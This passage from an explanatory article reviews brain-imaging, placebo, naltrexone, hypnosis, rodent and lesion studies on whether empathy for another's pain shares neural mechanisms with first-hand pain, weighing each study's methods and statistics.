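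The Colorado researchers had to build their own brain signature for observed pain. They scanned 28 volunteers on two days. On one day, the volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or left foot and rated how much it hurt. On the other, they saw pictures of mild, moderate and severe injuries to right hands and feet, imagined each injury happening to themselves, and rated how much pain they might feel. Each stimulus lasted 11 seconds, and each session had 81 trials. The average ratings for heat and pictures were nearly identical, so differences in reported intensity cannot explain differences between the brain patterns.

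To find the weights, the researchers first compressed the scans into components, each a set of voxels whose activity tends to rise and fall together. They then automatically selected the combination of components that best predicted the ratings of the pictures, discarding those that helped little. They repeated this, each time leaving out one volunteer and scoring that person's scans with weights from everyone else.

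| Comparison | Neurologic Pain Signature (first-hand) | New signature (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for the hottest than for the mildest heat | 100% | 64%, not reliably above chance |
| Higher score for the worst than for the mildest injuries | 32%, not reliably different from chance | 100% |
| Higher score for its own kind of pain than for the other | 100% | 89% |

Each signature ranked its own kind of pain correctly in all 28 volunteers but did not reliably rank the other kind. This result is the real evidence that the signatures are separate. Their weights also had a correlation of −0.03 across 104,360 voxels, so a voxel's weight in one signature is practically no guide to its weight in the other. That low correlation does not by itself prevent both scores from rising together. The weights in the three-voxel example correlate at −0.14, yet both scores would rise if an event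 raised the first two voxels by 1.

The signatures also relied on different regions. The most reliable weights for first-hand pain were in the anterior insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate (much of which is also called the mid-cingulate), the posterior insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. For observed pain, they were in the amygdala, the temporoparietal junction, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. The anterior insula, the region most often cited as the site of shared pain, contributed mainly to the signature for first-hand pain.

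In a standard activation map of the same scans, the anterior insula and dorsal anterior cingulate responded to both heat and pictures, as in earlier studies. Where the responses overlapped, however, the two signatures' weights were negatively correlated, at −0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate. The researchers also trained new patterns using only the voxels in these two regions. A pattern trained on heat did not predict the severity of the pictures, and one trained on pictures did not predict the intensity of the heat. Accuracy was below 54 per cent in every test.

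The second half of that test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the local patterns barely worked for observed pain. Patterns trained on pictures ranked other pictures correctly in 71 per cent of volunteers in the insula and 57 per cent in the cingulate. In a search of the whole brain using 181,129 small spheres, the best sphere explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in ratings of the pictures, and the best prediction from one kind of pain to the other explained 1.7 per cent. If a small region carries hardly any detectable information about observed pain, failing to find shared information there means little. The researchers concluded that small regions were not enough to represent observed pain, and they based their argument on the whole-brain signatures.

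### Hands and feet

The hand and the foot occupy different places in the brain's maps of the body. If people understood someone else's pain using the map for their own, the hand area should respond more to the sight of an injured hand and the foot area more to the sight of an injured foot. The Colorado researchers tested this by training a classifier to separate upper-limb from lower-limb trials.

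The method succeeded in 93 per cent of volunteers for both heat and pictures. With heat, the informative voxels were in the areas anatomy predicts: the primary somatosensory cortex on the side opposite the heated limb, and the middle and posterior insula. With pictures, none of these areas contributed in the expected way in either hemisphere. The informative voxels were instead in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, and in the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex.

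The equal accuracies are not very informative, because a picture of a foot differs from a picture of a hand in many ways that have nothing to do with pain. The locations are more interesting, because they suggest that volunteers who imagined an injury to the hand did not reproduce the activity that heat on the arm would have caused. This result seems to conflict with the many findings of somatosensory activity in people who see an injury, but the somatosensory cortex could respond to injuries in general without its hand and foot areas distinguishing between hand and foot injuries. The researchers called this part of their evidence preliminary.

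### Two further samples

The researchers then tested the signatures on scans from other laboratories. In one set, 28 women felt a probe press on the right thumbnail. The Neurologic Pain Signature gave a higher score for the stronger pressure in 71 per cent of them. This is a modest result from only five trials at each strength, but it suggests that the signature is not confined to heat.

Only the other set included observed pain. Fifteen men received shocks to the left ankle and, separately, judged whether the people in photographs of hands and feet were in pain. The Neurologic Pain Signature scored higher for shocks than for photographs in all fifteen. The observed-pain signature scored higher for photographs in eleven of the fifteen (73 per cent). That is too few to rule out chance, although the average difference was statistically reliable.

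Even if its result is correct, this second test was less demanding than the first because it compared responses to photographs with responses to shocks. A signature built from responses to pictures might well score higher for pictures whether or not anyone in them is hurt. A stricter test would have compared the painful photographs with the harmless ones.

During the review of *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, the editor, Peggy Mason, found the data convincing but was "puzzled by the long record of studies concluding the opposite". The researchers replied that most earlier studies had looked only for similarities, compared pain with loosely matched control conditions, and relied on whether regions were active. The second reason is the most persuasive, because attention or alarm could produce the same overlap.

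### What else differs between heat and pictures

Heat on the forearm and a photograph of a crushed hand differ in more than whose pain is involved. They reach the brain by different routes. Heat also builds up over several seconds and hurts most after the stimulus ends, while nothing happens to the body of a person looking at a photograph. Brain signatures built from these two kinds of stimuli might therefore separate sensation on the skin from sight more than they separate one's own pain from another person's.

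The Colorado researchers had anticipated some of this. They had fitted the observed-pain signature to differences between milder and worse injuries, which should largely remove whatever all the pictures had in common. When they rebuilt it without the occipital cortex, which handles vision, it still ranked the worst injuries above the mildest in 93 per cent of volunteers but did not rank the heat reliably. Because the heat had been applied to left limbs and the pictures had shown right limbs, they also swapped the left and right halves of the rebuilt signature. The swapped version was still 79 per cent accurate for the severity of the pictured injuries, and exactly 50 per cent accurate for heat.

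The main argument for separate signatures was that each can change without the other. Severe heat is more alarming and harder to ignore than mild heat, so if the observed-pain signature measured only alarm, its score should have risen with temperature, but it did not. This is a good answer to the suspicion that alarm explains all the findings in this literature. It does not establish that the signatures differ because of whose pain it is, since how the pain reaches the brain also differs.

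A fairer comparison needs the same kind of pain in both cases. Pictures of injuries cannot provide this, because experimenters cannot injure volunteers to match them. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, used electric shocks for both. An arrow showed whether the volunteer or the experimenter would be shocked, lightning symbols showed how strongly, and the same videos of the experimenter's hand or foot played in both cases. The shocks to the experimenter were faked. Brain scans of felt and observed pain were harder to tell apart in volunteers who report feeling pain when they see it, so studies of ordinary volunteers may miss shared brain patterns that are present in a minority.

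The Colorado volunteers had to imagine each injury happening to themselves and rate the pain they would feel. The researchers chose this task because earlier work had found that it strengthens activity in the insula, cingulate and somatosensory cortex, which should make overlap with felt pain more likely. They reasoned that a lack of overlap even then would strengthen the case for separate patterns. But volunteers imagining their own hand being crushed may not be thinking about the person in the picture at all. The signature may therefore track imagined first-hand pain, which is only one of the ways people can respond to someone else's injury.

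The method was also poorly suited to finding shared patterns. The researchers fitted one signature to heat and another to pictures, which is like deriving the weights (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 2, 0) in the three-voxel brain without trying (0, 1, 0). They acknowledged that a method tuned to find shared patterns would predict pain regardless of its source. In addition, the Neurologic Pain Signature's score fell below zero for every group of pictures, because the pictures activated regions where it has negative weights, including visual areas and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This could have hidden any response to the pictures in its positively weighted regions, much as the third voxel cancels the second in the example.

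The observed-pain signature ranked the heat correctly in 18 of 28 volunteers (64 per cent), where chance would give 14. If the true figure were 64 per cent, a study this small would fail to distinguish it from chance more than half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that first-hand and observed pain have largely different whole-brain patterns, but much weaker evidence that they have nothing in common.

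### A pattern for observed pain that also follows heat

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, studied a far larger sample of 238 people. Co-author Tor Wager had helped to develop the Neurologic Pain Signature and to write the 2016 paper. The volunteers saw hands and feet in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, and faces expressing pain. For comparison, they saw harmless versions, such as a knife cutting vegetables, and neutral faces. They only had to watch attentively.

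The researchers trained one brain pattern to distinguish painful from harmless pictures of limbs and another to distinguish pained from neutral faces. In people left out of the training, the limb pattern was 96 per cent accurate and the face pattern 88 per cent. The limb pattern was also 69 per cent accurate on faces, and the face pattern was 78 per cent accurate on limbs. A wounded hand and a grimacing face look very different, so the patterns must partly reflect something more general than the pictures' appearance.

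To test whether unpleasantness alone explained this, the researchers applied both patterns to further scans of the same volunteers looking at upsetting pictures without pain and at neutral ones. The patterns distinguished the two kinds of picture with only 58 and 61 per cent accuracy, and their parts in the mid-insula, the middle stretch of the fold, did no better than chance. However, a pattern trained on the upsetting pictures identified painful pictures of limbs with 70 per cent accuracy, so the response to painful pictures overlaps somewhat with negative emotion in general.

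They then combined limbs and faces into a single pattern for observed pain and applied it to scans from another experiment, in which 33 people who had not contributed to the pattern received heat at six temperatures between 44.3 and 49.3°C. The pattern scored high heat pain above low heat pain 94 per cent of the time, and its scores correlated at 0.51 with the pain people reported. For the mid-insula part alone, the figures were 88 per cent and 0.44. The pattern trained on upsetting pictures did not follow the heat reliably, with a correlation of 0.10.

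This is the best evidence so far that a whole-brain pattern learned purely from other people's pain also tracks one's own. It is hard to reconcile with the 2016 result, and the weights of the two signatures for observed pain are almost uncorrelated (0.04). One of the paper's reviewers complained of being "left wondering what is correct now" and suggested repeating the analysis with samples as small as the earlier study's. Zhou and colleagues did find that a pattern trained on pictures of limbs predicted heat pain better when they built it from more people. They also suggested that the instructions might explain the difference, since their volunteers only watched while the earlier ones imagined and rated the pain. The reviewer doubted this, because people who pay less attention to others' pain usually show less activity in the insula.

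The sample-size explanation is the more convincing of the two, but some doubt remains about what the pattern shares with heat. A signature's score is a weighted sum, so it can rise even when two patterns don't resemble each other. In the three-voxel example, the weights for observed pain add up to 1, so raising every voxel by 5 would raise the score by 5, although a uniform rise is not a pattern. The mid-insula receives nociceptive signals, and heat may simply raise activity across most of it. If the weights there are positive on balance, the score will rise with the temperature. This would again be overlap in activity, but harder to recognise.

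Another reviewer objected to the controls. A knife close to someone's fingers is not neutral, and faces showing other emotions of equal strength would have tested specificity better than an assortment of upsetting scenes. Zhou and colleagues conceded that the scenes varied more than the pain pictures, which could have lowered the accuracy for the scenes. They also tested the combined pattern on an older set of emotional pictures, some of which showed badly wounded people. Its accuracy was 67 per cent, against 59 per cent for the painless scenes, a difference that is at least in the direction expected of a pattern related to pain. Nobody has yet tested the pattern on a list as long as the one Zaki and colleagues proposed, which included lost money, disgusting pictures and arithmetic.

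### The signatures on new volunteers

Other laboratories can apply a finished signature to their own scans without refitting it. Li and colleagues (2024) applied the Neurologic Pain Signature and both signatures for observed pain to three sets of scans of people looking at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations. If first-hand and observed pain had wholly separate patterns, the Neurologic Pain Signature should not have distinguished the two kinds of picture.

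In two of the three sets, the scores were higher for painful pictures. One was a group of 40 people who rated the pain they felt in their own bodies, and the other was a group of 64 who only watched. The third set, of 71 people, showed no reliable difference, whether they imagined the scenes happening to themselves or to someone else. For the first two groups, the researchers had deliberately recruited many people who report feeling pain when they see it. These people made up 22 of the 40 and 39 of the 64, compared with perhaps a quarter of the general population. In the group of 64, people who do not report such pain showed no difference. A signature for first-hand pain can therefore respond to the sight of pain, but the response may be weak or absent in most people.

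The two signatures for observed pain performed worse on new scans than their accuracies on the original data would suggest. They differed in how well they recognised observed pain, and neither one's scores differed between people who feel others' pain and people who don't. Researchers cannot yet treat either signature as a general measure of observed pain, let alone of empathy.

### Imagined and predicted pain

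The 2016 volunteers may in effect have been imagining their own pain, so a comparison of imagined and felt pain is relevant. *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, a 2025 preprint, reports an experiment in which nine people, each scanned for more than seven hours, felt pain and imagined pain at eight places on the body. With that much data per person, researchers can study each brain separately instead of averaging across people whose anatomy differs, but nine people are a weak basis for claims about everyone.

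Felt and imagined pain both activated the posterior insula, which receives nociceptive signals, and regions with no particular link to nociception. But when people imagined pain in a given place, no nociceptive region reliably reproduced the pattern evoked by real pain in that place. This agrees with the 2016 analysis of hands and feet, and it is a more demanding test because it covered eight body sites instead of two. Felt and imagined pain did share patterns elsewhere, including in the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus. The 2016 researchers had found separate whole-brain patterns, so the new result supports them on the location of pain but counts against them if they are taken to deny that any patterns are shared.

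*Pain Expectations*, also a 2025 preprint, comes closer to studying another person's pain than work on imagined pain in one's own knee does. Thirty-three people, working in pairs, chose between certain and risky pain relief, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for their partner. They put a price on each choice, then felt or witnessed the resulting pain and rated its strength. They avoided risk more when choosing for their partner, paid more to relieve their partner's pain, and rated it as stronger than their own.

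The researchers estimated from the choices how much pain a person expected, how uncertain it was, and how far the actual pain differed from the expectation. Brain activity increased with the amount of pain expected for the partner, but not with the amount volunteers expected for themselves. Uncertainty activated the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, in both cases, and more strongly for the partner. The anterior insula responded to surprising pain in both cases. Its response did not depend on whether the pain was worse or better than expected, although a region that encoded how much the pain hurt would be expected to show this difference. A loud tone or a flash of light can also be surprising, so the shared response may not be specific to pain.

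## What happens to empathy when pain or its circuits are altered

Scans can show that first-hand and observed pain activate the same region, and pattern analysis can show how similar the activity is, but neither can show that one response depends on the other. A passer-by's anterior insula might respond to a stranger's trapped finger because the passer-by's own pain system is weakly active, or because trapped fingers are startling. To separate these explanations, researchers have to alter pain or its circuits. If people use their own pain system to respond to another's pain, then reducing their own pain should weaken that response. If the two responses only share the same tissue, a person could lose much of one and keep all of the other.

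These experiments are hard to interpret because no treatment changes only pain. A painkiller may dull other emotions, and people who believe they have taken one have new expectations as well as less pain. Volunteers also usually receive the same shocks as the other person, so they may judge that person's pain by their own, assuming that a shock that barely hurt them can't have hurt the other person much. This kind of perspective-taking would make judgements of another's pain follow a person's own pain even if the two shared no brain process.

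### Placebo painkillers

Placebo analgesia is pain relief from a treatment with no active ingredient, in someone who expects it to work. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used it to lower volunteers' own pain. They randomly assigned 120 students to a placebo group or a control group. Each student met a supposed second volunteer who worked for the researchers. Electrodes on the back of the student's hand delivered half-second shocks. The researchers first found two shock strengths for each student, one that the student called very painful but bearable and one that was clearly painless.

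A doctor then gave the placebo group a pill and described it as an approved, effective and expensive painkiller. Fifteen minutes later, the researchers secretly weakened the shocks they gave these students, so that the pill seemed to work. They made it clear that the other volunteer had taken nothing.

In the scanner, an arrow showed who would receive the next shock, and its colour showed whether the shock would hurt. When it was the other volunteer's turn, the student saw a photograph of that volunteer's face, either pained or neutral, although the volunteer never actually received a shock. After about a third of the trials, the students rated on a seven-point scale how painful their own shocks were, how painful the other person's shocks were for her, and how unpleasant it felt to them when she was shocked. The second rating is a judgement about someone else's experience, while the third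 is a report of the student's own feeling.

All three ratings were lower in the placebo group. Rütgen and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The values were 0.79 for the students' own pain, 0.52 for the other person's pain and 0.44 for unpleasantness. The left anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex also responded less in the placebo group, both to the students' own shocks and to the other person's. The right anterior insula responded reliably less only to the students' own shocks.

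Placebo relief depends partly on the body's own opioids, so a second experiment used naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. All 50 volunteers went through the placebo procedure, but half also received naltrexone and the other half an inert pill. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings than the inert-pill group for their own pain (*d* = 0.62), the other person's pain (0.70) and their own unpleasantness (0.63). Their ratings were about the same as those of the control group in the first experiment, so naltrexone seems to have cancelled the placebo effect on all three. This counts against the idea that volunteers reported less pain only to please the doctor, because a wish to please should not depend on opioid receptors.

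The naltrexone result does not rule out the yardstick explanation. The drug restored the volunteers' own pain, and that alone could have changed how they judged the other person's pain. Rütgen and colleagues say the drug's effect on empathy may have been indirect.

The researchers also excluded ten people from the first experiment because the placebo had not worked on them. That makes sense in an experiment about the consequences of pain relief, but it removes unsuggestible people from the placebo group while leaving them in the control group, which might explain some of the difference between the groups.

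A separate laboratory in Rome reproduced part of the result. Vecchio and De Pascalis (2021), in *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia Responding*, compared 63 students with and without a placebo painkiller. On a seven-point scale, the placebo lowered the students' own pain by 0.59 on average and its unpleasantness by 0.40. Their estimates of the other person's pain did not change, but their estimates of how unpleasant the shock was for her fell by 0.21. Because these were judgements about another person, whereas the Vienna students had reported their own reaction, the Rome experiment provides little evidence about shared feeling.

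### A placebo on one hand

The placebo pill relieved pain throughout the body, so it could not show whether people use the sensory component of their own pain to understand someone else's. If they do, numbing only the right hand should weaken the response to another person's injured right hand more than to an injured left one. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, having registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

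The researchers applied a gel to each volunteer's right hand and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. The left hand received what they called a control gel. The two gels were almost identical, and neither contained a drug. The researchers again secretly weakened the shocks to the treated hand to strengthen the volunteers' belief in the anaesthetic. They recruited 78 people but excluded 20 who did not respond to the placebo and 13 for other reasons, leaving 45. In these people the placebo worked very well, with the shocks scoring 3.64 on the treated hand and 5.26 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 8.

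The volunteers then looked at photographs of everyday accidents and at harmless versions of the same scenes. Each photograph showed both of one person's hands, with an arrow pointing to the left or right one. The volunteers rated how painful the scene was for that person and how unpleasant it was to look at.

| Painful minus harmless pictures | Left hand (untreated in the volunteer) | Right hand (treated in the volunteer) |
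|---|---|---|
| Pain judged in the other person | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Volunteer's own unpleasantness | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Treating the volunteers' right hands did not reduce the pain they judged in pictures of right hands, or how unpleasant they found them. In a Bayesian analysis, the judged-pain data were about 8 times more likely if there was no reduction than if there was one, and the unpleasantness data about 14 times more likely. The somatosensory cortex showed no reduction either. The anterior insula responded more strongly to pictures of right hands, the opposite of the prediction. The treated hand was always the volunteer's dominant one, so right-hand pictures may have attracted more attention.

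This is good evidence against the idea that people use the pain state of their own right hand to understand someone else's pain. It leaves open whether relief in one hand reduced the response to other people's pain in general. Hartmann and colleagues had earlier shown the same pictures to 38 people without any placebo. Those people found the painful pictures more unpleasant than the placebo group did (5.05 against 4.08) but rated the pain in them about the same. That fits a general effect of the placebo on feeling, but the comparison was exploratory and involved different people doing a longer task. The earlier group also found the harmless pictures slightly more unpleasant, which an effect limited to pain would not explain.

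### Naltrexone without expectation

In the placebo experiments, people expected to feel less pain. To remove this expectation, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave volunteers a drug without telling them what it was. Thirty-five people came to the laboratory twice, at least a week apart, and took 50 milligrams of naltrexone on one visit and an inert pill on the other, in random order. The researchers told them the pills improved the scanner's signal, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which.

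When the body is hurt, it releases opioids that reduce pain, so blocking them should make pain worse. If empathy for pain relies on the same opioid system, blocking it should also make another person's pain seem worse.

In the shock task from the 2015 experiments, volunteers instead rated their own pain lower after naltrexone (*d* = −0.43) and found it less unpleasant when the other person was shocked (*d* = −0.36). Their judgements of how much she was hurting fell less, and that drop was not reliably different from zero (*d* = −0.21). When they held a hand in cold water in another test, naltrexone did not reliably change how soon the hand hurt or how long they could keep it there. That test began only 45 minutes after the pill, perhaps before the drug had taken full effect.

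The experiment's evidence consists entirely of ratings, because the brain scans showed no meaningful activity in the empathy task. The scanner and the task were probably not synchronised, and the researchers did not notice until they had finished collecting data. They had already lost seven of their original 42 volunteers because of a faulty shock machine.

Braunstein and colleagues emphasise that participants' own pain and their unpleasantness at the other's pain rose or fell together, and take this as evidence of a shared opioid mechanism. Their theory does predict this, whatever the direction of the change. But the failed prediction weakens the claim about opioids, because nobody can say with confidence what the drug did. When earlier studies gave naltrexone to people whose opioid system had not first been activated, some found more pain, some less and some no change. The drug has more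 consistent effects after a placebo or another treatment has released opioids for it to block, which may be why it had the expected effect in 2015.

Naltrexone might instead have made people drowsy or emotionally flat. Braunstein and colleagues reply that general dulling should also have lowered judgements of the other person's pain, which naltrexone did not reliably do. But those judgements did fall a little, and the experiment was too small to show that they fell less than the other ratings. With 35 people, the 95 per cent range extends about 0.34 either side of each *d*, so the ranges for −0.36 and −0.21 largely overlap. When the researchers analysed ratings of own and other's pain together, naltrexone lowered ratings of painful shocks, and the effect did not differ reliably between own and other's pain (*p* = 0.077).

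The result for unpleasantness (*p* = 0.043) is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Braunstein and colleagues did not correct for testing three ratings, arguing that each test addressed a separate hypothesis. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.017. The result for own pain (*p* = 0.016) would just meet it, but the result for unpleasantness would not.

They also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, which tests whether one change can account statistically for another. Changes in the volunteers' own pain accounted for the changes in both ratings of the other's pain, leaving no direct effect of the drug. This result would be expected if empathy depended on a person's own pain, but also if the drug made people use the lower part of every scale, since the same person gave all the ratings in the same session. Braunstein and colleagues advise caution about this analysis. They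 also note that the findings on placebo relief and empathy all come from their own laboratory and still need independent replication, which the Rome experiment provides only in part.

### Expectation and emotional blunting

Hiding the drug helps to separate the effects of expectation from those of pain relief. In the 2015 study, volunteers who believed they had taken a painkiller judged the other person's shocks to be clearly less painful. In the 2026 study, the drug barely changed this judgement in volunteers who had no such belief. Braunstein and colleagues suggest that the earlier volunteers may have carried their own expected relief over to the other person, even though they knew she had taken nothing. If so, part of the 2015 result was an egocentric error in judgement. The effect on unpleasantness is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared in people who expected no relief.

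A more serious rival explanation is that painkillers blunt emotion in general. Tully and Petrinovic (2016), in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*, describe an experiment in which paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) reduced empathy for other people's physical pain and for their social pain, such as the hurt of rejection. But Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, gave volunteers 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo, without telling them which, and found that the drug also reduced their sharing of other people's positive feelings, which does not require a pain system. *A pill as a quick solution*, a study of everyday painkiller use, also notes that researchers have linked painkillers with weaker reactions to emotionally arousing pictures. Paracetamol is therefore poor evidence that empathy for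 pain depends on pain in particular.

Braunstein and colleagues list double-blind studies of psilocybin, LSD, MDMA and alcohol. In almost all of them, the drug changed how much people felt for others but not how well they recognised others' states. Braunstein and colleagues cite this pattern to support their own finding. It can also support the blunting explanation, because it suggests that many drugs easily change the emotional side of empathy, including drugs with no special connection to pain.

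Placebo studies provide a better answer to this objection. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, tested placebo painkillers on unpleasant touch as well as on pain. The placebo reduced the unpleasantness of touch too, both first-hand and when it happened to someone else, but the opioid blocker reversed only the effects on pain. Hartmann and colleagues reported that the placebo did not affect pleasant touch. Placebos therefore seem to dull unpleasant experience through more than one process, one of which involves opioids and affects both pain and empathy for pain.

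Hypnosis can reduce pain without drugs. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) had an anaesthetist hypnotise volunteers and suggest that their right hand was insensitive to pain. They scanned 20 people with and without hypnosis and analysed data from 17. Under hypnosis, the temperature had to be about 1.3 degrees higher before people called the heat painful. The painful heat was therefore hotter under hypnosis, but it produced less activity in the left posterior insula and the right amygdala.

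The volunteers also saw photographs of hands in surgical scenes, some painful and some merely unpleasant to look at. Without hypnosis, the painful scenes produced more activity in the amygdala, anterior insula, thalamus and periaqueductal grey than the unpleasant ones. Under hypnosis, this difference disappeared. Drowsiness and a general loss of attention are unlikely explanations, because the volunteers were no slower or less accurate at picking out left hands, and their brains still responded strongly to occasional pictures of other body parts.

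It doesn't exclude a loss of emotional response, because the occasional pictures had no emotional content. Of the insula and amygdala, only the amygdala changed in the same place for both heat and pictures. The insula changed at the back for heat and mainly at the front for pictures. Under hypnosis, activity in the amygdala became more closely linked with activity in a right prefrontal region that helps people control their reactions. So hypnosis may have helped volunteers regulate their response to the pictures without removing a pain process that the response needed. Braboszcz and colleagues could not collect ratings of how people felt, which would have helped to test this.

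Researchers can also cause pain and measure its effect on empathy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation on Pain Empathy*, gave 26 people a painful or painless shock to a finger about two seconds before each picture of a hand. After painful shocks, people found pictures of injured hands more unpleasant, but their ratings of harmless pictures did not change. If the shocks had simply irritated people, they should have rated both kinds of picture as more unpleasant, although a picture of someone chopping vegetables may have little room to become more unpleasant. An unpleasant noise before each picture would be a useful control, since any bad experience might make the next one worse.

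### Recording and silencing cells in rodents

In animals, researchers can measure single cells and switch off the brain region that contains them. One human neuron responded both to a patient's own pain and to the sight of a pinprick, and researchers have found more neurons of this kind in rats. For *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2019), Carrillo, Han and colleagues implanted electrodes in 17 rats. Each rat watched another receive shocks to the feet. In separate sessions, the researchers tested its response to pain by applying a painful laser to its paws or tail, and its response to fear by playing a tone they had earlier paired with shocks.

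Carrillo and colleagues followed 84 cells through all the sessions. Of these, 59 fired more when another rat received a strong shock than when the shock went to an empty grid. Of those 59 cells, 28 also responded to the painful laser and 14 to the feared tone, but only three responded to both. Most of the cells that responded to another rat's shock and to the observer's own pain or fear were therefore selective, usually for pain. A cell that signalled only alarm should have responded to both the laser and the tone.

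The researchers also trained a statistical model to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the firing of the observer's cells. Without further training, the model could estimate the strength of a laser applied to the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between estimated and actual strength. A model trained on the laser could not estimate the other rat's shock (0.13), unless the researchers restricted it to the 11 cells with suitable data that responded to both (0.60). The cells with the clearest signal for the other rat's pain also carried information about the observer's own pain, but many cells with a clear signal for the observer's own pain carried no information about the other rat's. A pattern fitted only to first-hand pain could therefore miss a code shared by both.

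The researchers injected muscimol, a chemical that temporarily silences neurons, into the cingulate of a separate group of rats. Rats normally freeze when they see another rat shocked, but the six treated rats froze much less than eight rats that received salt water. Both groups froze equally at a tone they had learned to fear, so the treated rats could still feel fear and freeze. The cingulate is therefore necessary for a normal reaction to another rat's shock. But muscimol silences every neuron nearby, not just those that respond to both the rat's own pain and another's, so the experiment cannot show that these shared cells were responsible. Carrillo and colleagues did not test whether the treated rats felt less pain themselves.

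The observers had all received foot shocks weeks earlier, because rats without that experience show little distress at another's shock. Carrillo and colleagues suspect that a rat in pain hears its own squeaks and learns to connect the sound with the feeling, so that another rat's squeak later activates the same cells as its own pain. On this account, the animal acquires the shared code by being hurt. The tone is also an imperfect control for fear, because it signals pain to come, whereas the laser hurts at once.

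*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a review, discusses whether the observers merely copy what they see. It reports that rats do not imitate the jumps of a shocked companion, and that they freeze more overall but not in step with the companion from moment to moment. This suggests that the emotion spreads and not just the movement. Spreading emotion is only contagion. Affective sharing also requires the rat to know that the distress belongs to the other animal, and none of the experiments show this.

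Studies in mice have examined pathways leading out of the cingulate. Smith, Walcott and colleagues (2017), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex Contributes to Alcohol Withdrawal-Induced and Socially Transferred Hyperalgesia*, studied mice that became more sensitive to pain after living alongside mice whose sensitivity had risen during alcohol withdrawal. Smith, Asada and Malenka (2021), in *Anterior cingulate inputs to nucleus accumbens control the social transfer of pain and analgesia*, found that mice acquired pain after briefly meeting a mouse in pain, and pain relief after meeting one that had received morphine.

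Smith and colleagues used light to control selected neurons and found that both kinds of transfer depended on the connection from the cingulate to the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in motivation. In a summary of the work, Smith adds that the transfer of fear depended instead on the connection from the cingulate to the amygdala.

Alarm cannot explain the transfer of relief, because a mouse that becomes less sensitive to pain after meeting a comfortable companion is not reacting to a threat. The separate pathways for pain and fear also make it unlikely that the cingulate sends out one general distress signal. However, the experiments measured the bystander's own state, so they too show that pain and relief can spread, but not whether a mouse understands anything about its companion.

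### Damage to the human brain

Brain injuries are the nearest human equivalent to silencing a region. Hillis (2013), in *Inability to empathize*, explains that a lesion can show that a task needs a particular area, whereas a scan identifies areas that take part in the task. Her review covers people who lost some of their ability to empathise after a stroke or other local injury. Damage to several areas had this effect, but the studies were small and few reported a deficit in one specific component of empathy. Lesions also rarely match the boundaries of a region, and surviving areas may take over some of the lost function.

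Gu and colleagues (2012) found that patients with damage to the anterior insula were slower and less accurate at recognising other people's pain, whereas patients with damage to the anterior cingulate did not have these difficulties. This contrasts sharply with the result in rats, but the rat experiment measured whether an animal froze at another's pain, while this one measured whether people could recognise pain. Rütgen and colleagues cite the study as evidence that empathy for pain needs the anterior insula, but it doesn't show that the patients lacked a pain process. The insula also responds to tones and flashes, so damage there might make many kinds of noticeable event harder to judge.

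### What changes: feeling or judging?

The human experiments that measured both own pain and responses to another's pain give a more consistent answer about feeling than about judging.

| Experiment | Own pain | Judgement of the other's pain | Own unpleasantness at the other's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rütgen and colleagues, placebo pill | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Rütgen and colleagues, naltrexone added to placebo | Restored | Restored | Restored |
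| Vecchio and De Pascalis, placebo pill | Lower | No change | Not measured |
| Hartmann and colleagues, placebo gel on one hand | Lower in that hand | No difference between hands | No difference between hands |
| Braunstein and colleagues, naltrexone alone | Lower | No reliable change | Lower |

When a treatment changed people's own pain generally and researchers asked how unpleasant another person's pain felt to them, their ratings changed in the same direction. The effects are small to medium and nearly all come from one laboratory, but they persisted in the one experiment that removed the influence of expectation. It is reasonable to conclude that a person's own pain state influences how bad they feel when someone else is hurt. It is less certain whether this link is specific to pain or applies to unpleasant feelings in general, and the answer may differ between treatments.

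People's judgements of others' pain clearly followed their own pain only in the Vienna placebo experiments, where volunteers had a reason to expect relief and could judge by their own reduced pain. The shock task also made judging easy, because the arrow's colour indicated whether the shock would hurt and the photograph showed a pained face, so someone who felt nothing could have given a sensible rating. A person's own pain may matter more when the evidence is ambiguous, for example when a patient hides their discomfort or describes an unfamiliar kind of pain, but none of these experiments tested that.

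The passer-by who has taken a painkiller may therefore wince less and feel less upset when the car door closes on the stranger's finger, while still knowing that it hurts.

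## People who cannot feel pain, and people who feel the pain they see

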